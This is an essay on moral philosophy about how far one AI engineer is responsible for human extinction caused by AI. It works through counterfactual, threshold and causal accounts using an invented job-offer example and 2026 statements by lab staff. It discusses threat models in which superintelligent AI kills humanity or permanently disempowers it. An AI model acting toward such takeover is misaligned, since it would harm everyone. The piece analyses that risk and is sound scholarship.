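# One person's responsibility for human extinction caused by AI

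## The question and an example to test answers on

One person's responsibility for human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is a problem in moral philosophy about people whose work adds a little to a danger that many others also add to. It mainly concerns engineers and researchers at AI companies, though investors, suppliers and officials face versions of it. Philosophers have long argued about who is responsible for harms that many people cause together, such as pollution or an unjust war. Extinction is a difficult case because it may never happen, and if it does, nobody will be left to work out who caused it.

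The problem became public in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of making a language model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research into making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which he expected to come from AI systems that improve their own successors. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for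 aligning such a system.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, posted his own thread and stressed that he spoke only for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees are more concerned. He said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible rivals. He said he stays because he hopes his safety research will lower the chance of the worst outcomes.

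None of the three wrote that he was helping, or had helped, to kill anyone. They wrote that AI might do the killing and that companies are racing and gambling. People outside the industry interpreted this differently. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took the posts as an announcement by a company's own staff that they are building a weapon of mass destruction, may be unable to keep it from going off, and do not intend to stop. The columnist Billy MacInnes, in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, told readers not to blame the AI, because the people who develop and promote it "will be the ones that kill all humanity".

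Even MacInnes writes in the plural, though. He names no single engineer who will kill all humanity, and it is hard to see how he could. The difficulty is getting from what a group did to what one member did. If a thousand people together do something terrible, it does not follow that each of them did it, that each did a thousandth of it, or that nobody in particular did anything.

The difficulty would not go away if the staff didn't mean what they write. If an AI system does kill everyone, the engineers who built it will have played the same part in causing it whether they believed the warnings or thought them marketing. Their beliefs affect whether they deserve blame, but blame is only part of what people mean by responsibility. The staff also seem to be sincere. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) relays the charge from critics that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate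 the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, finds this implausible because people in this circle have argued in print since at least 2008, when the subject still counted as science fiction, that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life.

### Cause, difference and blame

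"Is she responsible?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether she is causally responsible, meaning that she is one of the causes of the outcome, whether or not she is to blame. The second is what difference she made. This is her counterfactual contribution, the probability of extinction if she acts minus the probability if she does not. The third is whether she is morally responsible, meaning that she is open to blame or praise for an act or its outcome.

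In ordinary cases the answers tend to agree, so ordinary speech can afford to run the questions together. A burglar who breaks a window caused the damage, made the difference between a whole window and a broken one, and is to blame. But it takes little to pull the answers apart:

- A nurse injects a patient from a vial that the factory mislabelled, and the patient dies. Her injection caused the death and made all the difference to it, and she is not to blame.
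- Two arsonists, neither aware of the other, set fire to the same house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Neither man made a difference to whether the house burned down. Hardly anyone would conclude that neither caused it, and nobody would let them off.
- A man shoots at his neighbour and misses. He caused no injury and is plainly to blame for something.

People arguing about work on AI often answer one of these questions as though it were another. "Someone else would have done it" is a claim about the difference a person makes, but people usually offer it as a defence against blame. "The AI did it, not me" is a claim about causes. "I joined to make it safer" concerns her motives and perhaps her effects, and leaves open whether her work was among the causes. Coxon's thread ended by urging researchers at the laboratories not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their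 heads down. He and Hubinger agree about the danger, but one of them left over it and the other stayed, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. They disagree about what a person in their position ought to do, and a better estimate of the risk might not resolve that.

### What the risk is a risk of

Estimates of the risk vary widely. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99% and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, says only that it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Half of the respondents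 gave a probability of 5% or more to extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to the question's framing.

Some of this spread comes from people estimating different things. Extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and also any permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. If people survived but lived permanently under the control of machines, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses nearly the same definition. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, it counts as existential any event that causes either extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

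Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans, while the survey question covered both outcomes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in the week of the posts, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as adding that "most people could die", so he is describing an existential catastrophe that might stop short of extinction. The term "AI risk" also covers much milder events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median expert probability of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Because that threshold is so far below extinction, the 62% figure is a poor starting point for estimating one person's part in the risk of extinction.

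A second ambiguity is between responsibility for an outcome and responsibility for a risk. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody is not responsible for any death, but many people would still say he wronged the children on the pavement. This ambiguity matters for AI because extinction is less likely than not on most of the estimates above. Suppose the true probability is 10%. Then there is a 90% chance that no extinction will occur, so if people are responsible only for outcomes, the staff of every AI company will most probably have no extinction to be responsible for. Whether imposing a risk can wrong someone when the harm never happens is a separate dispute.

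### Why the judgement has to come first

Most ways of holding people responsible begin after a harm has occurred. Investigators establish what failed, a court hears both sides, and the guilty party compensates the victim or is punished. After human extinction, there would be no victim to compensate, no defendant to punish, and nobody to work out from the records whose system did the killing or which engineer's work that system could not have done without. Fear of being held responsible later cannot restrain anyone beforehand either, because everyone can see that it won't happen. It might still be true that a certain engineer was one of the causes, but nobody would be left to act on that fact.

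(The argument is weaker for an existential catastrophe that leaves survivors. They could at least ask who brought them to it, though people under the lasting control of machines may be in no position to hold a trial.)

So a useful judgement must come before the event and rest on what people can know then: roughly how large the danger is, what her job would be, and what others are likely to do. Regulators already judge aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors in advance, and Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from any of these. But regulators can use records of past failures, whereas a probability of human extinction is, as The Next Web notes of Hubinger's, a personal estimate of something unprecedented rather than a measurement. Regulators also judge products or companies, and seldom have to tell one engineer in advance how much of the danger she is responsible for.

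### Ana's job offer

An invented case makes it easier to compare answers. Ana is an engineer. Developer A, one of three companies that are trying to build superintelligence, offers her a job. She takes the warnings seriously and wants to know what she would be responsible for if she accepted. The facts are these:

- Developers A, B and C each have a 10% chance of building a system that kills everyone.
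- The three chances are independent, and one such system is enough.
- A has 1,000 staff, counting Ana if she joins, and its 10% divides evenly among them, at 0.01 percentage points each.
- 8 billion people are alive.

Humanity survives only if all three developers avoid building such a system. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and the chance of extinction is the rest:

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1%.

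The total is a little less than the 30% that simple addition would give, because the three chances overlap. There is a 2.8% chance that at least two of the developers would build a lethal system, and addition counts those cases more than once. The overlap will matter because it includes the cases in which A's failure changes nothing, since B or C has failed as well.

The numbers are assumptions made for the example, not estimates. The total of 27.1% is above Hinton's range and far below Yampolskiy's figure, but it is no better supported than the three 10% figures it was calculated from. Fixing the numbers gives every account of responsibility the same facts, so if two accounts disagree about Ana, they must disagree about responsibility rather than about AI.

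Several of the assumptions are unrealistic, and independence is probably the least realistic. AI developers hire from one another and train their systems in similar ways. If Marks is also right that the field has methods for nudging AI systems towards better behaviour but none that robustly aligns them, whatever defeats A's precautions may well defeat B's and C's. The total risk would be 10% if the three could only fail together, and 30% if no two could ever fail together. The example's total is near the top of that range, but for any given level of risk per company, the real total may be nearer the bottom.

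In a real company, the risk is not spread evenly across employees. Somebody who designs training runs for the largest models adds more risk than somebody who runs the payroll, and a safety researcher may reduce it, as Marks hopes he does. Ana gets an average share only so that her role does not decide the answer before anyone has explained why roles should count.

The example also assumes that no developer affects another. But Marks gives the belief in a race as one reason developers continue. If Ana's work helps A move faster, B and C might cut their testing to keep up, and she would have raised three risks instead of one. The effect could also run the other way. Goedecke describes a belief, common among AI researchers, that the first superintelligence would stop all rival projects. On that view, an engineer who helps a careful developer finish first might lower the total risk, which is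 one reason people who fear extinction work at AI companies.

The example also simplifies how extinction would happen. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive path to catastrophe, on which a very capable system causes one abrupt event, with an accumulative path, on which smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Ana's example assumes the decisive path but ignores the order of events. It treats three lethal systems as if they could all appear, when in practice nobody would be alive to build a second after the first. On the accumulative path, there might be no single lethal system, so it would be unclear what "A's 10%" referred to.

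Finally, the example leaves open whether another engineer would take the job if Ana turned it down. That question is nearly decisive on some accounts of responsibility and almost irrelevant on others.

Four kinds of answer are open to her:

- Ana is responsible for the difference she makes, which is the amount by which extinction becomes more probable if she takes the job.
- Ana is responsible if everyone dies and her work is among the causes, even if everyone would have died without her.
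- Ana is responsible for a share of the total risk, which some rule divides among all those who contribute to it.
- Ana is responsible for what she knowingly takes part in and for the danger to which she exposes other people, however little her own work adds to the total.

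## Responsibility as the difference a person makes

The first possible answer is that Ana is responsible for whatever change she makes to the probability of extinction. The larger the change, the more responsible she is, and if everything would go the same way without her, she isn't responsible at all. This is roughly how a consequentialist would answer, since consequentialists judge whether an act is right or wrong by comparing its results with those of the alternatives.

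The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, starts from an easy case. A man runs a factory and lets poisonous waste into a stream. A girl in the village downstream drinks the water and dies. She would have lived if he had got rid of the waste safely, and that is enough for a consequentialist to condemn him. Kagan adds that what matters in this case is how the history of the world would have gone if the man had acted differently, not whether he "caused" the death in some strict sense.

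The same test suits Ana's situation well because she is choosing between two futures, one in which she works at A and one in which she doesn't. Most of what B, C and A's other staff do will be the same in both, so it can't be a reason to take the job or refuse it. Ana can also apply the test in advance, because it requires only probabilities.

Other ways of counting responsibility can lead people to make bad choices. Kagan takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which five people save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If each rescuer claims a fifth of the credit, or five lives, the fifth rescuer could defend staying with the group even if someone elsewhere would die without her help, since five lives are more than one. If she instead asked what difference she would make in each place, she would go, because the group could save all 25 people without her.

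If responsibility is the difference a person makes, a person who makes no difference has nothing to answer for. Some people dislike this implication, but *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, defends it for the extreme case in which everyone else is determined to cause a harm and certain to succeed. One person's refusal would then be pointless, and the post blames the people set on doing the harm. Real engineers may never face such a case.

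However, Kagan's test is for deciding what to do, so it doesn't by itself establish what Ana is responsible for. To draw a conclusion about responsibility, a consequentialist has to add that people are responsible for the results they could have foreseen and avoided. That seems reasonable, but it means that the relevant quantity is the difference Ana can *expect* to make when she decides. If she takes the job and nobody dies, she will have had no effect on the death toll, but she will still have made extinction more likely.

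### Ana's contribution in numbers

Written out, Ana's counterfactual contribution is

P(extinction if she takes the job) − P(extinction if she does not).

Company A as a whole adds 8.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The risk is 27.1% with A, and it would be 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19%, if A closed down and B and C carried on unchanged. A adds less than its own 10% risk because it makes a difference only if B and C both avoid building a lethal system. The chance of that is 81%, and 0.10 × 0.81 gives the same 8.1 points.

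Now suppose that Ana turns the job down and her post stays empty. A's risk falls by her 0.01 percentage points, or 0.0001, and this too matters only if B and C both avoid disaster:

0.0001 × 0.81 = 0.000081.

So Ana's work raises the probability of extinction by 81 in a million, or about 1 in 12,300. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 648,000 expected deaths, meaning the number of people who would die multiplied by the added probability. Her decision will almost certainly not affect whether anyone lives, but there is a small chance that it will determine whether humanity survives.

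But A would probably hire someone else. If the substitute would do 90% of what Ana would have done, only a tenth of the work depends on her, and the contribution falls to 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.81, or 8.1 in a million.

| What would happen otherwise | Addition to the risk, per million | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A does not exist | 81,000 | 648 million |
| Ana's post stays empty | 81 | 648,000 |
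| A substitute does 90% of her work | 8.1 | 64,800 |
| A substitute does all of it | 0 | 0 |

Ana does the same work in the last three rows. They differ only in what the substitute would have done, which is the part of the calculation she can't observe.

The result is just as sensitive to the other companies, even if Ana's own work stays the same. The 81% depends on the companies' risks being independent. If the three could only fail together, removing A would leave the risk at 10%, and neither A nor Ana would contribute anything. If no two could ever fail together, her contribution would be 100 in a million. And if her work pushed B and C into cutting corners, so that each of their risks also rose by 0.01 points, she would add about 243 in a million.

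### Counting in microdooms

People who work on AI safety have tried to estimate how much their own careers reduce the risk. A set of simple models from 2023 measured this in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. Averting one microdoom is roughly like saving 8,000 lives, if the catastrophe would kill everyone. The models came with a warning that they were extremely naive and assumed an existential risk from AI above 20%.

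The best known of the three assumes diminishing returns: the benefit rises with the logarithm of the workforce, so each doubling adds as much as the last. It assumes that 350 people now work on AI safety, that the ideal workforce is 100,000, and that growing the field from nothing to that size would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points. It estimates that one additional career averts 49 microdooms, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The calculation is 0.2 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000), which comes to a little under 50 in a million.

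A second model assumes that the 350 people are already lowering the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of this. The median person then averts 31 microdooms and someone at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is 286 because a few people at the top raise it. The third model assumes that each newcomer reduces the risk by the same amount. If growing from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, each newcomer averts about 10 microdooms.

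These results scale directly with guesses that a full-sized field would lower the risk by 20 points and that the present one lowers it by 10. The models also assume that safety work lowers the risk, which some people dispute. Still, because everyone alive is at stake, even a tiny change in the probability of extinction counts for many lives. The lowest result, 10 microdooms, would equal 80,000 lives on the models' own conversion.

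A later attempt, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, accounts for how far someone else would have done the same work, which the 2023 models left out. It expresses its result as an equivalent amount in donations, using the charity evaluator GiveWell as the standard. It estimates that one early-career safety researcher is worth a few million dollars in donations per year, on assumptions the author considers very conservative. The author endorses the post only as an illustration of what follows from AI-sceptical assumptions, and tells readers to put in their own numbers.

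These figures count only people who are alive now, and including people who might live later makes them enormously larger. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk, Part 1* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives today. At that rate, Ana's 81 in a million would count as much as 810 billion lives. The post calls such values "a bit on the high side", and its series aims to show mistakes in how people reach them. Whoever is right, 648,000 expected deaths among living people are serious enough.

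### Average and marginal contributions

The first of the 2023 models also shows why a person's average contribution is a poor guide to the difference she makes. By its formula, the 350 people already in the field have lowered the risk by 0.2 × ln(350) ÷ ln(100,000), or about 10.2 percentage points, an average of about 291 microdooms each. The next person to join averts only about 50. The average is nearly six times this marginal contribution.

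Early researchers took the most useful work, so by the time 700 people are in the field, the next recruit averts about 25 microdooms, well below the average. The second model's figure of 286 is also an average (10 percentage points divided by 350 people), so a graduate thinking of joining would be wrong to read it as her own expected effect.

Ana's example hides this difficulty by assuming that A's risk divides evenly among 1,000 staff. Each additional person then adds exactly the average, 81 in a million, and the 1,000 contributions add up to A's 8.1 points. Contributions to real work are seldom this even. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) describe a farmer who needs to clear a lump of hardened magma from her land. It is too heavy for one person and just light enough for two. The farmer arrives first and achieves nothing. When her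 wife joins her, they lift the lump, so her wife's marginal product is one lifted lump, although she is no stronger than the farmer.

At A, too, individual contributions could add up to more or less than the company's 8.1 points. If A needs every one of its 1,000 staff to build anything dangerous, any one of them could remove the whole 8.1 points by staying away. Their contributions then add up to 8,100 points, even though a probability can't exceed 100%. If A has 1,000 staff but could do exactly the same with 900, no single refusal changes anything and the contributions add up to zero, although the company is just as dangerous as in the first case.

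A consequentialist can accept all this. Each number measures the difference one person would make by staying out alone, and there's no reason a thousand such numbers should add up to anything in particular. But people who ask how much of the risk is Ana's usually expect the parts to make up the whole, and here they don't. The companies' contributions don't add up to the total risk either, since three contributions of 8.1 points make 24.3 and the total is 27.1. The missing 2.8 points come from overlapping cases, in which removing any one company would change nothing, so on this account no single company is responsible for them.

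### The harmless torturers

Many people would reject Ana's 81 in a million for a simpler reason. A has 1,000 people and an enormous amount of code and data, and it is hard to believe that humanity's survival will ever depend on whether one engineer took a job. Perhaps her true contribution is zero and the figure is just an artefact of dividing 10% by 1,000.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky calls this line of thought the Problem of Collective Harm. *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* describes a wide range of cases in which people together cause something terrible, but each can argue that he has no reason to refrain because his own act makes no difference. Nefsky writes that if nobody can say where that argument goes wrong, morality will be powerless where it ought to have force.

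Her central example is Parfit's Harmless Torturers. A victim is connected to an electric shock machine whose dial has a thousand settings, starting at no current. A thousand torturers each turn the dial up one notch, and each notch adds too little current for the victim to feel the change. By the last notch he is in agony. Each torturer can point out that the victim would have been in just as much pain if that torturer had not taken part.

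Another version involves benefits. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they could pour into a cart for ten thousand men dying of thirst in the desert. One pint, shared among the men, gives each about a drop, which is too little for him to notice. It therefore seems that nobody has a reason to give, but if nobody gives, the men stay thirsty.

Kagan replies that the torturers case, as described, is impossible. If the victim were asked at every setting whether he is in pain, he would say no at the first and yes at the last. But if one notch never made a difference to how he felt, his answer at each setting would have to match his answer at the one before, so he would still say no at the last. A single notch must therefore have changed how he felt, and one of the torturers turned it, even if nobody knows which.

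Nefsky objected in 2011 that Kagan dismisses an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough grains does. Few people conclude that there is one particular grain whose removal makes the difference. The puzzle may arise because the word "heap" is vague, and "in pain" seems vague in the same way. Gunnemyr writes in *Making a vague difference* (2024) that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion is false.

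The philosopher Brian Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* gives a better argument for that conclusion, based on how much pain the victim is in rather than whether he is in pain. If every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which it plainly isn't. So at least one setting must be more painful than the one before. The victim may be unable to notice the difference, but people can miss small differences in their own sensations, just as a thermometer can fail to register a small difference in heat. His inability to notice therefore doesn't show that the pain is no worse. This argument seems right, and it doesn't require a solution to the sorites paradox.

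Extinction is an easier case than torture. Pain comes in degrees, but extinction hardly does, if at all, because at any given time either someone is alive or nobody is. The risk of extinction does come in degrees, and the counterfactual formula measures them. If A's 1,000 posts are filled one at a time, the risk goes from 19% with no staff to 27.1% with all of them. The thousand steps must add up to 8.1 percentage points, so they can't all be zero. The philosopher Allan Gibbard used an argument of this form in 1971 about people who cheat on their use of a strained gas supply. He reasoned that if the combined effect of all the cheating is a calamity, at least one of the individual effects must be bad.

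The torturers case is a closer match for existential catastrophes that leave people alive. If humanity handed over control to machines one decision at a time, there might be no single decision at which it became disempowered. Hedden also allows that two outcomes in such cases may be so hard to compare that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal either. A series of steps could then end in a worse outcome even though no single step made things worse. He thinks a consequentialist can still condemn most of the steps, but only by relying on a more contested theory of choice.

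### A small chance of crossing a threshold

Gibbard's argument shows that somebody's step must raise the risk, but not that Ana's does. Kagan includes uncertainty like Ana's in the calculation, which he works through for a shopper buying a chicken.

A butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so most purchases have no effect on how many chickens a farm raises and kills. But a shopper who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25 = 1 more chicken killed, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement after every sale. This is true for any crate size. If the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, she has a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens, and the expected effect is still one.

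(Kagan corrects a natural misreading of this. It isn't only the 25th customer who makes a difference. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the order by going home. If 67 people do, then two crates are on their way whatever any one of them does, and the 50th customer is as powerless as the rest.)

The argument carries over to A. Suppose that A's danger is all or nothing. It can build its risky system only if at least T of its posts are filled, and below T its risk is zero. Nobody knows T, and every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. With the other 999 posts filled, Ana's matters only if T is exactly 1,000, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If it does matter, it matters to the whole 8.1 points:

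1/1,000 × 0.081 = 0.000081.

Her expected contribution is again 81 in a million, whether each engineer adds a little risk or all the risk arrives at once when the number of engineers reaches an unknown threshold. In the second case, "My part is too small to matter" is true of almost every engineer, but it is no comfort to any of them because none knows whether it is true of her.

Kagan accepts an exception to the argument. If a reliable caller told the shopper that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens today, she would know that hers was the 67th and that buying it would change nothing. A consequentialist would then have no objection to the purchase, leaving aside its influence on others. Kagan treats such calls as rare.

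### How much people know about the threshold

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, the philosopher Mark Budolfson (2018) imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts in his basement at the start of each month. He sells between 14,000 and 16,000 and lets his neighbour burn the rest as fuel. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next, so one more sale could in principle trigger 5,000 more shirts. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer should expect to cause about one extra shirt. But anyone who knows Richard's sales figures knows that he is very unlikely to sell exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

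Budolfson argues that the chance of tipping a threshold should not be put at 1/n merely because n people are involved. That would be reasonable only if people had no idea where they stood in relation to the threshold, and they usually have some. Supply chains contain buffers that absorb the effect of a single purchase. For example, wholesalers sell spare meat to dog-food makers, and ranchers get through a bad year by feeding their cattle less. He makes the same point about switching off the lights at home, which he thinks has practically no effect on how much electricity power stations produce.

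An AI company could also have buffers. A might employ more engineers than it needs, or its progress might depend on the supply of chips, and in either case an empty post would delay nothing. If Ana knew that T was no higher than 900, her expected contribution would be zero. If she knew instead that A had few engineers to spare, and that T was equally likely to be any whole number from 951 to 1,000, her chance of tipping would be 1 in 50. Her contribution would then be 1,620 in a million, or almost 13 million expected deaths, which is twenty times the original figure.

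Hedden replies to Budolfson that buffers move thresholds but don't remove them. Buffers make one purchase less likely to cross a threshold, but they usually make the effect larger if it does. Budolfson disputes the second part, saying that ranchers' decisions hardly respond to a tiny change in price. Hedden replies that this may be true over a year, but consequentialists care about the long run, in which lower profits lead some ranchers to leave the business. Budolfson also stipulates that the customer in his T-shirt example knows where the thresholds are, but Hedden doubts that anyone, expert or not, knows this about the world's chicken supply.

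Hedden concedes the main logical point, that a person's expected effect cannot be proved equal to the average effect by reasoning alone. Whether the two are equal depends on her evidence. For example, voters who can see from the polls that an election is lopsided have less reason to think their votes will make a difference.

Ana seems to be a bit like both the voter and the shopper. People inside a company often have a fair idea of whether an empty post would delay the work, so Budolfson's warning applies to her on that question. But nobody has anything like a poll on how much more work separates the field from a lethal system. The T-shirt verdict requires positive evidence that the threshold is a long way off, and a person who takes the warnings seriously will not think she has it. Ignorance of the danger therefore can't reduce Ana's figure to zero, though slack at A might reduce it a lot.

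Ana's contribution might count against the job even if it were far below 81 in a million. Hedden points out that if a chicken's suffering far outweighs the pleasure of eating it, buying one could be wrong even if the expected increase in production was only a hundredth of a chicken. If slack at A cut Ana's contribution to a hundredth, it would still be 0.81 in a million, or 6,480 expected deaths.

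This dispute also matters to non-consequentialists. Nefsky considers several proposed reasons to refrain from an act even if refraining would make no difference, such as fairness or belonging to the group that does the harm. She argues that these reasons are hard to establish unless the person's act could play a significant part in bringing about the outcome.

### When nobody can estimate the chance

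All of these calculations require a probability of tipping the outcome. Côté and Steuwer ask what to do when there is no usable probability. They criticise effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. They argue that its charity evaluators practise "myopic marginalism", which means assuming from past results that the next dollar will achieve about as much as earlier ones did. This works for mosquito nets, because a hundred more nets protect about as many people as the last hundred did, but it fails when benefits come in large steps rather than growing with each donation.

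Footbinding in China is one of their examples. It lasted for a thousand years because families feared that a daughter with unbound feet would not find a husband, and each family had reason to conform as long as the others did. Then a large enough minority stopped, and the custom disappeared within a generation. The first families to stop gained nothing and probably lost by it. An evaluator would have found no benefit from persuading any family before the one that made the minority large enough.

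Human extinction is an all-or-nothing outcome. No engineer hired by an AI company has yet caused it, so the observed marginal harm of hiring is zero. That would be true right up until an extinction, so the record doesn't show that the next hire is harmless. Similarly, one engineer leaving an AI company probably changes nothing, but the company may have to stop if enough leave, and no one knows how many that would take.

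Historical comparison doesn't help much either. Côté and Steuwer doubt that anyone can infer from the end of footbinding in China what share of families would need to abandon a different custom in a different country. Human extinction has no precedent to compare with. Côté and Steuwer also doubt that averaging over possible groups of contributors would help, since that requires knowing what each group would bring about.

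Without an estimate of the chance, Ana can't calculate her 81 in a million, but she still knows that her contribution lies between zero and the 8.1 points that A contributes as a whole. That range is wide, but its upper end is useful for anyone who can act with others. If she could persuade all of A's staff to refuse together, the effect would be 8.1 points wherever the threshold was. She can also compare jobs. Taking a post that the company can't otherwise fill adds more than taking one with a queue of equal candidates, and work that limits the pace of a project adds more than work that could run late without delaying the project.

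She can also ask how small her chance of tipping the world into extinction would have to be for the good she could do in the job to outweigh the expected harm. Suppose the job would let her do as much good as saving 100 lives, perhaps by giving away most of her salary. With 8 billion lives at stake, the expected harm equals that good when her chance is 100 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 80 million. So she only needs to judge whether her chance is above or below 1 in 80 million. If A is as dangerous as the example assumes, it would take a lot of slack to bring her chance below that.

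Some people prefer options with known odds, and others are content to act on a best guess. Côté and Steuwer regard both attitudes as rational. Someone who prefers known odds might refuse A's offer mainly because she can't put a number on the danger, while someone content with a best guess might accept it on the same information.

The break-even test applies to too many people. The caterer who feeds A's engineers, the landlord who rents them offices and the recruiter who found Ana may each have more than a 1 in 80 million chance of making the difference. A consequentialist would sensibly advise all of them, including Ana, to weigh that chance against the good they do, and would tell Ana to worry more than the caterer if her chance is higher. But most people who ask about Ana's responsibility think that she differs in kind from the caterer, and a small difference between two tiny probabilities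 that nobody can estimate seems a poor way to explain this.

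## Responsibility as being one of the causes

On another view, Ana's responsibility depends on whether her work was one of the causes of the extinction. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be a true account of how it happened, including which system did it, who wrote its code and whose chips it ran on. That account would not depend on what would have happened if somebody had turned down a job.

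This view requires a way to tell causes from everything else, and the most familiar one gives the wrong answer when there are several dangerous companies.

### Two fatal shots

Lawyers usually use the but-for test to identify causes. Under this test, an act is a cause of a death if the death would not have happened without the act (Halpern, 2015, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*). This is close to the idea that responsibility is the difference a person makes, except that investigators apply the test afterwards to one actual death rather than beforehand to a probability.

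Suppose two hunters, acting independently, shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. As with the two arsonists who burned down the same house, neither hunter made a difference to the outcome. So on the but-for test, neither caused the death, although both wounds were fatal. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because there are more than enough causes to produce the outcome.

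Ana's example has the same structure if we change the numbers. Suppose that A, B and C will each certainly build a lethal system, and that all three systems will strike on the same day. The chance of extinction is 100% with or without A, so A's counterfactual contribution is zero. The same is true of B and C, so by the but-for test, none of the companies is a cause of the extinction.

The problem arises even when the outcomes are uncertain. With the original numbers, B or C also builds a lethal system in 19% of the cases in which A does. In those cases, A could truthfully say that people would have died anyway.

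Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, describe the legal scholar Friedrich Toepel as almost alone in accepting the strange result that neither of two such conditions is a cause. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory of causation relies on what would have happened otherwise, set these cases aside because he thought people had no firm opinions about them. Wright and Puppe reply that nearly everyone firmly believes that both conditions are causes, which is surely right about the hunters.

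### The system that kills first

Three systems are unlikely to strike on the same day, and it is more likely that one would kill everyone while the others were still unfinished. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and Halpern illustrates it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though she, not Billy, broke the bottle.

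Suppose A's system kills everyone in March, and B's would have done so in June. A's system is a cause and B's is not, but the but-for test gives the same result for both.

One possible repair is to describe the outcome more exactly, as extinction *in March*, which would not have happened without A. Wright and Puppe object that people can make anything a cause by adding it to the description. If the outcome is "the death of a man in a hat", his hat becomes one of the causes.

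An act can also cause a death that it postpones. Wright and Puppe cite a much-discussed case in which one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another, who doesn't know about the poison, empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst. Emptying the canteen killed him, even though he may have lived longer than if he had drunk the poisoned water. Similarly, if A's system disabled B's a day before B's would have killed everyone, and then killed everyone itself a year later, it would have caused extinction despite postponing it.

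(A delay is still a difference. If A's system kills in March instead of June, 8 billion people lose three months each, or 2 billion years of life in all. A consequentialist can hold A responsible for the lost months, but that is a much smaller charge than causing human extinction.)

### The NESS test

The NESS test was designed for cases like these.

 

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré published the central idea in 1959, and Richard Wright revised and named it in 1985. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) called Wright's work the most successful and influential of its kind in recent years.

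On this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The act has to be necessary to the set, but it doesn't have to be necessary to the outcome. For the first hunter, the test goes as follows:

1. List the relevant conditions that actually held. Both hunters fired accurately, the man stood in the line of fire, and he wore no armour.
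2. Choose a set of these that was enough to kill him. The first hunter's shot, the man's position and the lack of armour will do.
3. Take the first hunter's shot out of that set. The man's position and lack of armour would not have killed him, so the shot was necessary to the set and is a cause.

The second hunter's shot also passes the test, using a set that leaves out the first shot. Leaving a shot out of a set doesn't assume that nobody fired it. The man's hat fails the test and so is not a cause, because any sufficient set that includes the hat is still sufficient without it.

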